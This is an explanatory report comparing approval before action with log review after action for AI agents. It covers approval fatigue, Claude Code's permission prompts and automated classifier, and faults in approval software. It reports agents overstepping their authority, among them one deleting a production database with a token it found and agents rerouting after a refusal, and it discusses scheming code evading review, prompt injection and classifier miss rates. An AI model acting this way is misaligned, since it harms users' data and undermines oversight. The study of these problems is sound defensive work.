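# Overseeing AI agents by approving actions beforehand or reviewing logs afterwards

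## The two forms of oversight and the time available for correction

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to take actions on somebody's behalf, such as editing files, running commands, sending messages or buying things. People oversee agents in two ways. Under *synchronous approval*, the agent stops before an action and waits for a person to approve it. Under *asynchronous review*, the agent acts without waiting, and a person later reads the record of what it did. The choice between them depends largely on how soon a person learns of a mistake and how long the mistake can still be fixed.

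Suppose a small company asks an agent to clean up its shared drive by deleting duplicates and drafts that nobody has opened in years. One folder, "contracts_old", holds the only signed copies of some leases. If deletions require approval, the agent identifies the folder as stale and asks the office manager whether to delete it. She recognises the name and refuses, so the leases are kept, and the only drawback is that the agent had to wait for her to return from lunch. But if she has already approved forty requests that morning, she may approve this one too because of *approval fatigue*, the usual name for the decline in attention when a person faces many requests and most of them are harmless.

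With log review, the agent deletes the folder at 10:14 and moves on to the next one. The office manager opens the log the following morning, sees the deletion and checks the recycle bin. If the folder is still there, she restores it and the company has lost a few minutes. If the agent emptied the bin when it finished tidying, the folder is lost, even though the log accurately records the deletion.

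### Terms

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, call a system an agent if it takes in information from its surroundings, decides with some independence what to do, and acts toward a goal its user has set. The language model inside it only produces text. Ordinary software around the model, called the harness, turns that text into actions. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, therefore treat agency as a property of the model, harness and environment together.

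The harness is also where a person can step in after the model proposes an action and before it takes effect. The model proposes an action by writing a *tool call*, a structured request that names an operation and its arguments (delete, "contracts_old"). The harness checks the request against its rules, carries it out and returns the result to the model, which then chooses its next step. In an *automated check*, a program or a second AI model allows or blocks a tool call in place of a person. A *run*, which researchers also call a trajectory, is everything the agent does on one task from start to finish.

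An *action log* is a time-ordered record of the agent's actions with their inputs and results. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) describes logs that cover every model call, tool call and memory read or write, along with traces that link each action to whatever led to it. An *audit trail* is an action log that an organisation keeps so that others can later establish who did what, and on whose authority. An *interruption* happens when a person or a monitoring program stops an agent that is already at work. It differs from a refusal because the agent was not waiting for approval.

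### A slow approver is still an approver

Software vendors use the word "asynchronous" loosely. *Secure “Human in the Loop” Interactions for AI Agents*, by Auth0, which sells login and authorisation software, is a typical case. It recommends what Auth0 calls asynchronous authorisation. When an agent wants to buy some stock, the user gets a phone notification and can approve or reject the purchase at a convenient time. Auth0 advertises this as non-blocking because the agent can do other work in the meantime. But the purchase, which is the action that raises concern, still can't happen until the user approves it, so the approval is synchronous even if the user takes a long time to respond.

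The same holds if the answer takes days. In OpenAI's developer guide to approvals, a tool call that needs review makes the run record a request instead of executing the tool. If the reviewer is slow, the developer saves the state of the run and resumes it later, and OpenAI counts the whole thing as one run. (OpenAI's name for the pause is "interruption", which invites confusion with stopping an agent in mid-work.)

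Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, offer the clearest test, which is whether a person can intervene before the output takes effect, however much time has passed. If an office releases a batch of decisions only after someone has reviewed it, they call the arrangement "synchronous with latency". They also distinguish a gate, which a person must open before anything goes through, from a switch, which a person may throw but does not have to for the process to run.

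Code review causes the most confusion between the two forms. A programmer might give an agent a task in the evening and find a proposed change of several hundred lines the next morning. Nobody watched the agent work, but the change does not enter the shared codebase until someone merges it. If the company requires a reviewer to approve the change first, the merge is under synchronous approval, although the editing was not. Zhou and colleagues' category of post-execution review also covers both forms, because it includes cases where a person inspects the results before the agent commits them.

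*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) relies on this property of merging to answer the objection that a scheming agent's code could merge, build and reach a product before the agent is detected and taken down. The paper proposes reviewing code before it merges instead of auditing it afterwards, so that a slow review delays the pipeline rather than prolonging the exposure. For problems discovered only after a merge, it proposes quarantine. Engineers trace everything the agent has contributed since its last clean baseline, remove it from every build and check it again. A merge gate does not cover actions that take effect without a merge, such as emailing a customer overnight, which the reviewer learns of only afterwards.

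The opposite mistake is to count something as approval when it comes too late. Zhu and Cai write that if an agent has committed an irreversible action before it asks, "the interaction is notification rather than control". Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, say that a checkpoint placed after a payment or a delivered message "records consent too late". An approve button is therefore weak evidence of approval by itself, because the software may already have acted when the button appeared.

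The veto window is a middle case in which an action goes ahead after a set delay unless somebody objects. Baum and Laux class it as a switch. When the overseer is away, a gate blocks every action, whereas a veto window lets them all through. Amazon Web Services' *Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* warns that agents stall indefinitely at a gate if the approval step has no timeout and no reviewer is available. It recommends passing the request to a second reviewer or falling back on a safe default. If a developer sets the default to "go ahead", the gate becomes a veto window.

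### The timing condition

Once an agent has acted, a person can only repair, and repair has a deadline. The *correction window* is the time between an action and the point after which nobody can undo its harm. Let *r* be the wait until someone reads the log, *d* the time that person takes to decide that something is wrong, and *s* the time needed to stop the agent and repair the damage. Review prevents lasting harm only when

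*r* + *d* + *s* < correction window.

Computer security has a similar, older condition. Winn Schwartau's time-based security requires that *P* > *D* + *R*, meaning that protection must last longer than detection and reaction combined. In his example, a jewellery shop's alarm takes a second to notice robbers and the police take two minutes to arrive, so the window glass is useful only if it holds for more than 121 seconds. A company can improve its position with a faster response or thicker glass.

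The time available to correct an agent's mistake depends mostly on the system the agent acts on. Microsoft's *Restore deleted items from the site collection recycle bin* says that SharePoint, the company's file-sharing service, keeps deleted items for up to 93 days. If they stay that long, an office manager who reads the log once a week and needs an hour to restore a folder has months to spare. But if somebody empties the first recycle bin, the items move to a second one, which purges its oldest contents when it exceeds its quota and which an administrator can clear by hand. A cleanup agent with administrator rights could empty both bins within a minute. Microsoft keeps backups for 14 days after items leave the second bin, but it restores only whole site collections from them, not single files.

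The time available for correction can differ even for the same action. In April 2026 an AI agent deleted the production database of a customer of the hosting company Railway, using an access token it had found on the user's machine. Writing for Railway, Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that a deletion through the company's dashboard could be reversed for 48 hours, while the same deletion through its programming interface, which the agent used, took effect immediately with no undo. Railway managed to recover the data, though no customer could have counted on that, and then extended the 48-hour delay to all deletions. That delay is long enough for a company that reads its logs every day but too short for one that reads them only on weekdays, because 63 hours pass between six on Friday evening and nine on Monday morning.

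Even when there is time to correct an action, it may not be possible to undo it fully. An action is *reversible* if somebody can fully restore the earlier state, but restoring it can cause new problems. Waghmare and Sufi (2026) point out in *Can You Undo It?* that putting back an old copy of a file can erase a colleague's later work. Often the best available option is a *compensating action*, such as a refund, which offsets the first action without erasing it.

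Delay also lets the agent keep acting after a mistake. At 6 actions a minute, it takes 180 more actions if nobody reads the log for 30 minutes, and another 60 if the reader then thinks for ten minutes while the agent keeps working. Most of these actions may be harmless on their own, but some build on the error. After deleting the leases, for example, the agent might remove every link to them and then update the index. A clean reversal becomes less likely as more steps depend on the mistake.

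Wang and colleagues collected 695 incidents from two public repositories of AI failures. In 60 of them, the failure was visible, but nobody had a meaningful chance to stop the action before it took effect. In another 42, somebody tried to stop the agent or take over from it but failed to regain control, so *s* was longer than anyone had allowed for. These repositories contain only failures that drew public attention, so the counts are weak evidence of how common either problem is in everyday use.

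### How much harm each form avoids

Even when the timing condition is met, somebody has to notice the problem before it can be repaired. If an approver spots and refuses a bad action with probability *a*, approval avoids a share *a* of the harm. If reviewers read a share *p* of the logs, spot the problem in a log they read with probability *q*, and can still recover a share *v* of the harm by then, review avoids a share *p* × *q* × *v*. Both formulas are rough simplifications made up for this comparison.

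The numbers in the following table are also invented. The approver catches 40% of bad actions (*a* = 0.4). The company reads 80% of its logs, and its readers spot 70% of the problems in the logs they read (*p* = 0.8, *q* = 0.7).

| Share of harm still recoverable (*v*) | Harm avoided by approval | Harm avoided by review |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 40% | 56% |
| 0.9 | 40% | 50% |
| 0.7 | 40% | 39% |
| 0.3 | 40% | 17% |
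| 0 | 40% | 0% |

Review does better when nearly everything is recoverable, but approval does better once *v* drops below *a* ÷ (*p* × *q*), here about 0.71. If *p* × *q* is smaller than *a*, approval does better at every value of *v*. On the shared drive, *v* might be close to 1 for deleted files and close to 0 for e-mails the agent has sent, so review can be better for some actions in a run and approval for others. AWS's guidance sorts actions on a similar basis. Low-risk, reversible actions go ahead unattended, medium-risk actions proceed with the operator's knowledge, and high-risk or irreversible actions require approval.

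Someone who is good at reading logs may not be good at approving actions, so *a* and *q* may differ. Zhu and Cai observe that a user who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in the details of a later command, and that an operator who sees every tool call may miss the one that matters among hundreds. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tested both abilities with AI models as overseers. In one test, a model read the complete record of a failed run and proposed a single replacement action. The researchers then restored the simulated office to that moment, applied the fix and let the agent continue. In the other test, a model watched a run unfold and could step in once, before an irreversible action, without knowing whether the run would fail. GPT-6.1 Sol, one of the best models at explaining failures afterwards, was the weakest of the five live supervisors. The after-the-fact test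 was easier in one respect, because the model knew that something had gone wrong, while a person reading a routine log does not. The result supports keeping *a* and *q* separate, but does not give a value to either for people. Values of *a* have been measured for the permission prompts in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

In practice, *p* can be tiny. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, an Apollo Research report by Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), people at the leading AI companies review less than 0.01% of what internal agents do. At Anthropic, automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and people read about 50 of them. If those 50 were drawn at random from the flagged transcripts, *p* would be 0.0005, and an approver who caught one bad action in a thousand would do better than any log reader could. But the draw is far from random, because automated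 filters and AI-written summaries help determine which transcripts people read. Since *p* is the share of *harmful* runs that somebody reads, good filtering could push it far above the share of all runs that somebody reads.

The public record is thinnest on *v*. Shi and DiFranzo searched 63 public documents on agent systems, most of them research papers, for clear descriptions of each safeguard. They found them for monitoring traces in 37 documents, for the placement of checkpoints in 6, and for recovery in 2. The count covers only what developers publish, and they may well have recovery tools they haven't disclosed. Still, prospective users can seldom find out how much of the damage recorded in a log could be repaired, though they can usually find out that a log will exist.

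The formulas leave out the time lost to waiting, which is the main argument against approval. Pistillo and colleagues cite an Anthropic figure that sessions with its Claude models spend around 80% of their time idle, waiting for human input. The formulas also undervalue review because, as Baum and Laux note, periodic review of logs affects a system's future behaviour more than the decision already made. A reviewer who reads the log too late to save the leases can still remove the agent's permission to empty the recycle bin, so review is useful even when *v* is zero.

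### Low stakes

In *Low-stakes alignment*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2021) described when correcting an AI system after the fact is good enough. He called a situation low-stakes if "we care very little about any small number of decisions" and only the system's average behaviour matters, over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it. If the system starts to behave badly, its developers keep training it on what it did, and its behaviour changes "before anything irreversibly bad happens". Christiano wanted to simplify the research problem of finding a good objective for an AI to pursue. He had retraining in mind, but the same reasoning applies to the office manager, who can correct mistakes with a log and a restore button.

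His formal version sets a bound, *ρ*, on the damage any single decision can do, and adds a latency, *k*, the number of steps before the system can learn from what it did. The product *ρk* is the most damage the system can do before it is corrected, and the setting counts as low-stakes only when that product is small compared with everything at stake. In the cleanup example, *k* is about 180. If the worst a file operation can do is waste two euros' worth of somebody's time, the agent can do 360 euros of damage before anyone opens the log, and few companies would pay a person to approve each deletion. If a single operation can destroy a lease worth 50,000 euros, the agent can do up to 9 million euros of damage. Reading the log sooner lowers *k*, while Railway's 48-hour delay lowers *ρ* because a deletion that anyone can cancel does little damage.

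Christiano thought a low-stakes situation could still be unsafe. He imagined a world with so many safeguards that any big change had to happen in small pieces over thousands of days, and argued that things could still "deteriorate in a thousand tiny pieces each of which humans cannot understand". For example, an agent on the shared drive might rename a few dozen files a day by some scheme of its own. People could undo any of the renamings for months, but they would see no reason to from reading the log.

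## Permission prompts in Claude Code: how often people catch a dangerous command

The office manager in the shared-drive example saved the leases because she recognised a folder name in a request. The quantity *a* is how often approvers catch a dangerous request like that one, and Anthropic has measured it for Claude Code. Claude Code works on a programmer's own computer, where it edits code and runs shell commands. These are typed instructions to the operating system, and they can do anything from listing a folder to wiping a disk.

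Until August 2026, Claude Code by default asked the user before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. Anthropic's *permission modes* documentation now calls this Manual mode. The user sees the pending action and can allow it, refuse it, or choose "don't ask again". Users can also request a plan before any work starts. Claude then explores the project and proposes changes, but normally cannot edit the code until the user accepts the plan. If the user sends the plan back with corrections, Claude keeps planning.

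Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported in March 2026 that users approve 93% of permission prompts. By August, the share was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). But users rejected 39% of plans, and Anthropic infers that many people approve individual prompts by reflex.

The approval rate alone doesn't support that inference. If only one request in a hundred deserves a refusal, a flawless approver approves 99% of them. The 39% figure for plans probably includes many people who saw no danger but wanted the work done another way, since a user who wants changes to a plan can pick "No, keep planning". It does suggest that people read plans. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 experienced developers. They put effort into plans because a good one spares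 them repairs later, but they rarely watched the agent's individual steps.

Users' settings are better evidence that the prompts wore them down. By June 2026, 49.5% of people using Claude Code from the command line had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic says 5% allowed every command and another 43% had rules such as "any Python command", which are nearly as permissive because a Python script can do almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. The 97% figure therefore covers only requests that still reached a person.

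Anthropic and most researchers give approval fatigue as the explanation. Someone who has approved fifty harmless requests has learned that reading them takes time and changes nothing. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked 107 software practitioners about permission requests. Just under half said they read the requests carefully, a third said they skim them, and a fifth said they approve by default. A third had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Salerno and colleagues warn toolmakers not to treat repeated approvals as a lasting preference, since the person may only be tired. A "don't ask again" button does treat them that way, because someone who clicks it in a moment of impatience sets a standing rule.

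Some of this ends in damage. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents harming users' files and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt had shown a command without showing what it would do to the files. (Some reports fall into both groups.)

### The experiment with 1,053 testers

To measure *a* directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. Only the displayed text changed, so nothing dangerous ran if the tester said yes.

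The testers refused 143 of the dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The check blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, and testers refused 6 that the check allowed.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Check allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

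A company could use both methods by asking a person to approve any command that the check lets through. On these figures, that would have added 6 catches to the check's 937. The check missed 116 commands, and the testers would have refused about 16 of them if they had done as well on those as on the others. The commands that the check missed seem to have been harder for people to catch too.

Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% once they had answered 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed level. The drop looks like approval fatigue, but testers approved about five dangerous commands in six even early on, so fatigue built up during the session can't explain most of the failure. They may have brought the habit of approving from other work, or not cared much what happened to a project that wasn't theirs.

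The second possibility is the main reason to doubt that 13.6% describes ordinary users. A tester in somebody else's environment has nothing to lose and can reasonably assume the organisers have made it safe, whereas a programmer who sees a command that would affect her own database has more reason to stop and knows what the database contains. Testers may also be more careful than ordinary users in some ways, since people who know they are being evaluated often try harder.

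Anthropic also doesn't say whether the dangerous prompt came at a random moment. If it didn't, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless requests the testers refused either, so readers can't tell how much of the 13.6% came from recognising danger and how much from testers occasionally refusing requests for other reasons.

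Anthropic ran the study itself, comparing its own product with the feature it wanted to replace. It reports that Team and Enterprise customers who adopted the replacement ship about 25% more code changes. Anthropic also wrote the rules of the check that it compared with people, so the check had an advantage if Anthropic's idea of a clearly dangerous command was close to those rules.

Still, only a very large correction would close a gap of 75 percentage points. The ranking probably holds for people clicking through routine prompts, even if 13.6% is too low for people working on their own code. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) largely agrees in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a post named after Anthropic's article. He accepts that constant confirmation doesn't make people safe, but adds that the check still let 11% of the commands through.

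### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic's second comparison uses real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on the severity of any harm and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 corresponds to something like deleting rows from a company's live production database. Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained harm at that level or above that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode, the setting that uses the automated check.

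These are shares of *flagged* sessions, and Anthropic doesn't say how often its systems flag each kind. If they flag automatic sessions more than about 2.6 times as often as manual ones, the ranking flips and manual approval would look safer. For example, suppose that people run a million sessions in each mode, and that the systems flag 1,000 of the manual ones and 3,000 of the automatic ones. Serious harm would then have occurred in 63 flagged manual sessions and 72 flagged automatic ones.

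Users also don't choose their mode at random. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer accounts published by Anthropic, describes an engineer at the payroll company Gusto who uses auto mode for most things but checks each call by hand when a session touches live systems. If many users do the same, manual sessions will contain more serious accidents simply because more of those sessions take place where serious accidents are possible.

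It isn't clear that anyone approved the harmful actions. Many users allow whole classes of commands in advance, so Claude Code can do damage in Manual mode without showing a prompt for it. Anthropic doesn't report how many of the harmful actions a person saw beforehand, or whether human graders agreed with the model's scores, so the field data are consistent with the experiment but add little evidence.

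### The automated check

Auto mode became the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans on August 14, 2026. On nearly all accounts, current versions of Claude Code start interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor in this mode. Auto mode sorts actions into three tiers. The first tier covers read-only tools and anything the user's own narrow rules allow. Auto mode suspends broad rules, such as one that allows any Python command. The second tier covers edits to files inside the project. Actions in these two tiers run without further checks. Auto mode sends everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project, to a second AI model called the classifier.

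The classifier works in two stages. The first answers only yes or no and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it blocks an action, the second stage reasons about the same material at more length and may overturn the verdict. In tests that Anthropic published in March, the first stage alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 real tool calls by employees. Adding the second stage reduced that to 0.4%.

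The second look reduces safety somewhat. Anthropic had collected 52 real cases in which Claude overreached, meaning that it was trying to help but went beyond what the user had authorised. The first stage missed 6.6% of them and the full system missed 17%. With only 52 cases, the full system's true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards, so a person had probably caught some of them at a prompt. The sample doesn't include overreach that nobody noticed.

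In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, when a user said "clean up the PR", meaning a set of proposed code changes, the classifier treated this as permission for a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code. A human approver knows what she meant, but she can fall for a persuasive explanation from the agent. Anthropic removes the agent's prose and the results of its tool calls from the session before the classifier reads it, so these explanations can't mislead the classifier.

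When the classifier blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and looks for a safer route. After 3 blocks in a row or 20 in total, an interactive session returns to permission prompts.

Later tests gave lower miss rates on other kinds of cases. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, inserted artificial attacks into recordings of coding sessions. The classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Another firm, Trajectory Labs, tried prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. None of its 720 attempts succeeded in auto mode. But on average only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models even with the permission checks bypassed, so the result is mostly due to the models' own resistance. Willison wants more independent confirmation before he believes Anthropic has solved this problem.

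### Edits left for later review

Auto mode also relies on asynchronous review. Anthropic lets edits inside the project skip the classifier because the user can review them through version control, software such as Git that stores earlier versions of each file and shows what changed. On the measure used earlier, *v* is close to 1 for such edits, so asking about each one would add little. A command that deletes cloud storage has no such history, so the classifier checks it before it runs.

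The arrangement works only if the version history survives. If the folder isn't under version control, or the user hasn't committed her latest work, there may be nothing to restore. An agent could also destroy the history. Anthropic's list of actions that the classifier blocks by default includes several ways of doing so, such as force-pushes and commands that would discard unsaved changes. It also includes altering the session transcripts, which are the agent's action log, and merging a pull request that no person has approved. Much of the automated check therefore protects people's ability to review the agent's work later.

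The gap in this protection has widened since March, when the default rules blocked Claude from pushing changes directly to a project's main branch, the version everybody shares. According to the current documentation, Claude can now do this unless the hosting service protects the branch or the user asks to be prompted. An edit nobody has read can then reach colleagues within seconds. The old version is still in the history, but someone may have built on the new one by the time the user looks.

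### The case for redesigning approval

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, the AI researchers Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) start from the same fatigue but blame the design of the agents, and argue that "oversight degrades the overseer".

A good approver has to follow the agent's plan, know the work well enough to spot a wrong step, and foresee what that step might lead to. Current products make this hard because the user is trying to do her own job at the same time, and the agent determines the order and detail of its requests. She also gets worse at it with long use, as a programmer who has stopped writing code slowly loses the ability to judge it. Mitchell and colleagues draw on what Lisanne Bainbridge in 1983 called the irony of automation, that the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets for handling its failures.

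They add that training could make this worse. Developers often use people's approvals to judge and improve their systems. A tired user approves quickly when a summary is fluent and confident. If the developer counts that approval as a success, training will favour summaries that are easy to skim, even if nobody intends it, and these will make the next user less careful still.

In Claude Code, the argument counts against auto mode as much as against the prompts. Anthropic built an interface that constantly interrupted people with single lines of code, found that they stopped reading, and so decided to ask them less often. Vorwerck reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the previous default. Bainbridge would have expected users to do badly when the classifier has blocked three actions in a row and they finally get a prompt, because they then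 face an unusually difficult decision about a run they haven't been following.

Mitchell and colleagues propose organising the work around human attention. An agent could finish a logical unit of work and present all its changes together. Before a risky step, the software could ask the reviewer what she is assuming if she approves it, or have her record her own view before showing her the agent's recommendation. Employers could schedule breaks, rotate reviewers, have them regularly do the underlying work without AI, and choose people who don't benefit from approving actions. They could also plant known errors to see whether reviewers catch them. Anthropic did this in a single experiment with strangers, but a company could measure its own *a* by doing it routinely with its own staff.

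Mitchell and colleagues reject the objection that better explanations and fuller logs will be enough, because a weary user won't read those either and an explanation can increase trust in a wrong answer. Another objection is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. But an agent asks the user to authorise actions while it carries out a long plan, whereas a search engine only returns pages for her to judge.

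Mitchell and colleagues' weakest point is their claim that overseers lose their skills. Much of the evidence comes from self-reports and from other uses of AI, such as essay writing, and is not enough to tell how fast people get worse at supervising coding agents. They also concede that users may dislike systems that slow them down.

### Rare dangers and bare prompts

Anthropic's experiment reports results for only one kind of prompt, so it can't show whether approval fails in general or only in this form. Two smaller studies, neither by Anthropic, gave people something better to read than that prompt.

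In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them malicious. In one malicious request, the user had told the agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but the agent later asked to send the auditor a file with an innocent name that it had filled with the raw invoices. Volunteers approved 55% of the malicious requests when they saw a short description of the action, 43% when they saw its exact details, and 32.5% when they also saw the user's original instruction and a full log of the earlier steps.

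A fourth group saw the same facts as the third, arranged around a sentence stating the command's consequence, and approved 24% of the dangerous commands. The difference between the third and fourth groups could be chance, since each had only 20 people. The overall fall in approval of dangerous commands is much larger, and people were not simply refusing everything, since their approval of harmless requests fell only from 92% to 86%.

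Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested people from outside the software industry. In one group, 34 participants approved or refused each of 18 actions in a simulated day of travel and e-mail. Each prompt described the action in plain words, including any amount of money or recipient. Seven actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a 25-dollar lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants blocked 59.6% of these, or 68% excluding a phone call to the airport that nearly everyone allowed.

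| Study | What the approver saw | Share of requests that were bad | Bad requests caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Code's permission prompt | One planted per session | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues | Short description | Half | 45% |
| Hossain and colleagues | Details, instruction and full log | Half | 67.5% |
| Hossain and colleagues | The same facts, with the consequence stated | Half | 76% |
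| Yan | Plain-language description | 7 in 18 | 59.6% |

The rows differ in too many ways for a strict comparison, but Hossain and colleagues' volunteers caught 45% of malicious requests with hardly any context, over three times the rate of Anthropic's testers. The volunteers reviewed only 12 requests each, half of them malicious, so they had good reason to stay suspicious. More context raised the catch rate, but the 45% baseline would probably be lower where real danger is rare. Hossain and colleagues expect habituation to become the main risk when violations are rare, but they did not test this.

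Asking less often doesn't seem to be enough by itself. In another of Yan's groups, a model handled 8 of the 18 actions and left 10 to the participants, including all seven that went too far. The participants blocked 53.9% of those seven, no better than the people who had decided on all 18 actions. But 18 prompts are too few to tire anyone much, so this result is weak evidence about the hundreds that a programmer may see in a day.

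Poor context also handicaps automated checks. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give the example of a routine command that clears out old build files. Depending on a settings file in the project, the same command can delete temporary files or the source code and its history. Even an alert programmer can't tell which from the command's text. Their own system first runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace, then has an AI model judge what happened. On tasks that hid the damage inside an ordinary-looking tool, harm occurred in 7.8% of cases, compared with at least 35% with six existing systems.

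So the evidence is against frequent prompts with little context, but it leaves open whether people could do well with rare, well-explained ones. That matters a great deal when choosing between approval and log review. If log readers find 56% of problems, the invented figure from the earlier table, review does better than an approver who catches 13.6% once about a quarter of the harm is recoverable. It never does better than an approver who catches 76%.

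Better prompts take longer to read, however. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers needed a median of 16 seconds for the short description and 33 seconds for the version that stated the consequence. At a hundred requests a day, the longer version would take 55 minutes. Few people would put up with that, so even a redesign along Mitchell and colleagues' lines would need some kind of automated check to sort the requests first. Hossain and colleagues suggest that software block clear violations and pass uncertain cases to a person, stating what evidence is missing. The person would then have few decisions to make, but would never see an action that the software had wrongly allowed.

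Some of Vorwerck's engineers divide actions more simply, by type. The one at Gusto checks production work by hand, and an engineering manager at Garner Health has set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Both chose actions that are hard to undo, and they make only a few of these decisions, on matters they know well. These are much better conditions for an approver than the testers had, but nobody has published a catch rate for them.

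## Approval steps in agent software: whether a rejection stops the action

Catching bad payments helps only if the software follows the approver's decision. It must block a payment she rejects and, when she approves one, send that payment and no other. Several pieces of software handle her decision before a payment reaches the bank, and tests in 2026 found faults in a number of them.

### How an approval step works

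For example, an agent that pays a company's suppliers might read an invoice and propose a tool call to pay Brandt Tools 4,800 euros for invoice 2187. If the developer has marked the payment tool as needing approval, the harness records the call with its exact arguments instead of running it.

The harness then saves the run. LangGraph, a popular framework for building harnesses, stores the run's state under an identifier, usually in a database. Its maker, LangChain, says LangGraph then waits indefinitely. Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns* describes waits of months or years, during which no agent needs to be running.

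The agent often writes the description that the approver sees, so a dangerous command can come with a reassuring reason. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026), a catalogue of design decisions based on building one harness and trying out ten others, recommends putting the harness's own warning above the agent's words. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* also recommends showing reviewers the agent's reasoning, its data sources and the possible consequences.

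The manager's answer has to apply to the request she read. If the harness stores only one pending request and a new one replaces it just as she clicks "approve", she approves something she never read. Harnesses can prevent this by giving each request an identifier and refusing answers to requests that are unknown or already settled. OpenAI's Agents SDK, a toolkit for developers, normally limits an approval to the identifier of one tool call.

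Finally, the harness reloads the run and either executes the call or drops it. LangGraph restarts the whole step that paused, so any code before the pause runs again. If that code e-mailed the supplier, it does so a second time. LangChain tells developers to put such actions after the pause or make them safe to repeat. Cloudflare's tool for agents that write code also starts again from the top, but it takes the results of completed calls from a log. Joshi recommends telling the agent after a refusal who or what refused and that the action did not happen, because an agent told only "denied" is more likely to try another route.

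An approval step can't stop a payment if the agent can pay without asking. Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (2026), in *Guarded Commits*, point out that before agents, the person who approved a code change usually held the login used to merge it. Now the agent may hold the login while somebody approves the change elsewhere. A log entry reading "Alice approved" doesn't block any action or show which version Alice saw. The researchers propose giving the login to a separate component, which acts only if it finds an approval record that matches the item, the policy in force and the path the run took. Any later change to the item voids the approval. They tested the record-keeping on 271,035 past cases but have not tried the design in a working approval system.

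### A payment approved at 9:00 and made at 15:00

Suppose the finance manager approves the Brandt Tools payment at 9:00, and the software sends the day's payments to the bank at 15:00. At 11:30 the supplier issues a corrected invoice for 4,200 euros because one item never arrived. Whether the software still pays the original amount depends on what it does before sending the payment.

| What the software does at 15:00 | Result |
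|---|---|
| Sends the saved call, which includes the amount | Pays 4,800 euros, 600 too much |
| Runs "pay invoice 2187" and looks up the amount | Pays 4,200 euros, a sum the manager never saw |
| Compares the payment with the one she approved | Still pays 4,800 euros if the call includes the amount; holds the payment if the software looked it up |
| Also compares the invoice with the version she approved | Holds the payment and asks again |

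The lookup happens to produce the right amount here. If a fraudster had sent the new invoice, the same software would have paid the fraudster's amount on the manager's approval.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, argues that when an action takes effect, software should check that its approval is still live and covers this exact payment. The software should also check that the facts behind the approval still hold, that any earlier steps it depends on are complete, and that nobody has cancelled that part of the run.

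A single approval must meet all these conditions. Suppose a manager's approval of the original invoice is still live, and a colleague approves the corrected invoice at noon but withdraws that approval at one. Software that checks separately for a live approval and for an approval of the current version will accept the manager's approval for the first check and the colleague's for the second. It will then pay the corrected invoice, even though no live approval covers it.

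The check also has to be part of the same operation as the payment, or the invoice could change in between. That is difficult when one system holds the approvals and another makes the payments. Santos-Grueiro's solution is a short-lived, single-use permit for the exact payment. Withdrawing the approval doesn't cancel a permit already issued, so the payment can still go through until the permit expires.

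LangChain's own approval feature doesn't check whether the facts behind an approval have changed before the action runs. In one of Santos-Grueiro's tests, five models used the feature to change support tickets, and the facts behind each approval changed before the software carried out the write. All 28 writes went through, but none did when the check was added. A better model would have made no difference, because the models had no turn between the change and the write. LangChain's documentation advises developers to re-read prices, stock levels and policies after a long pause.

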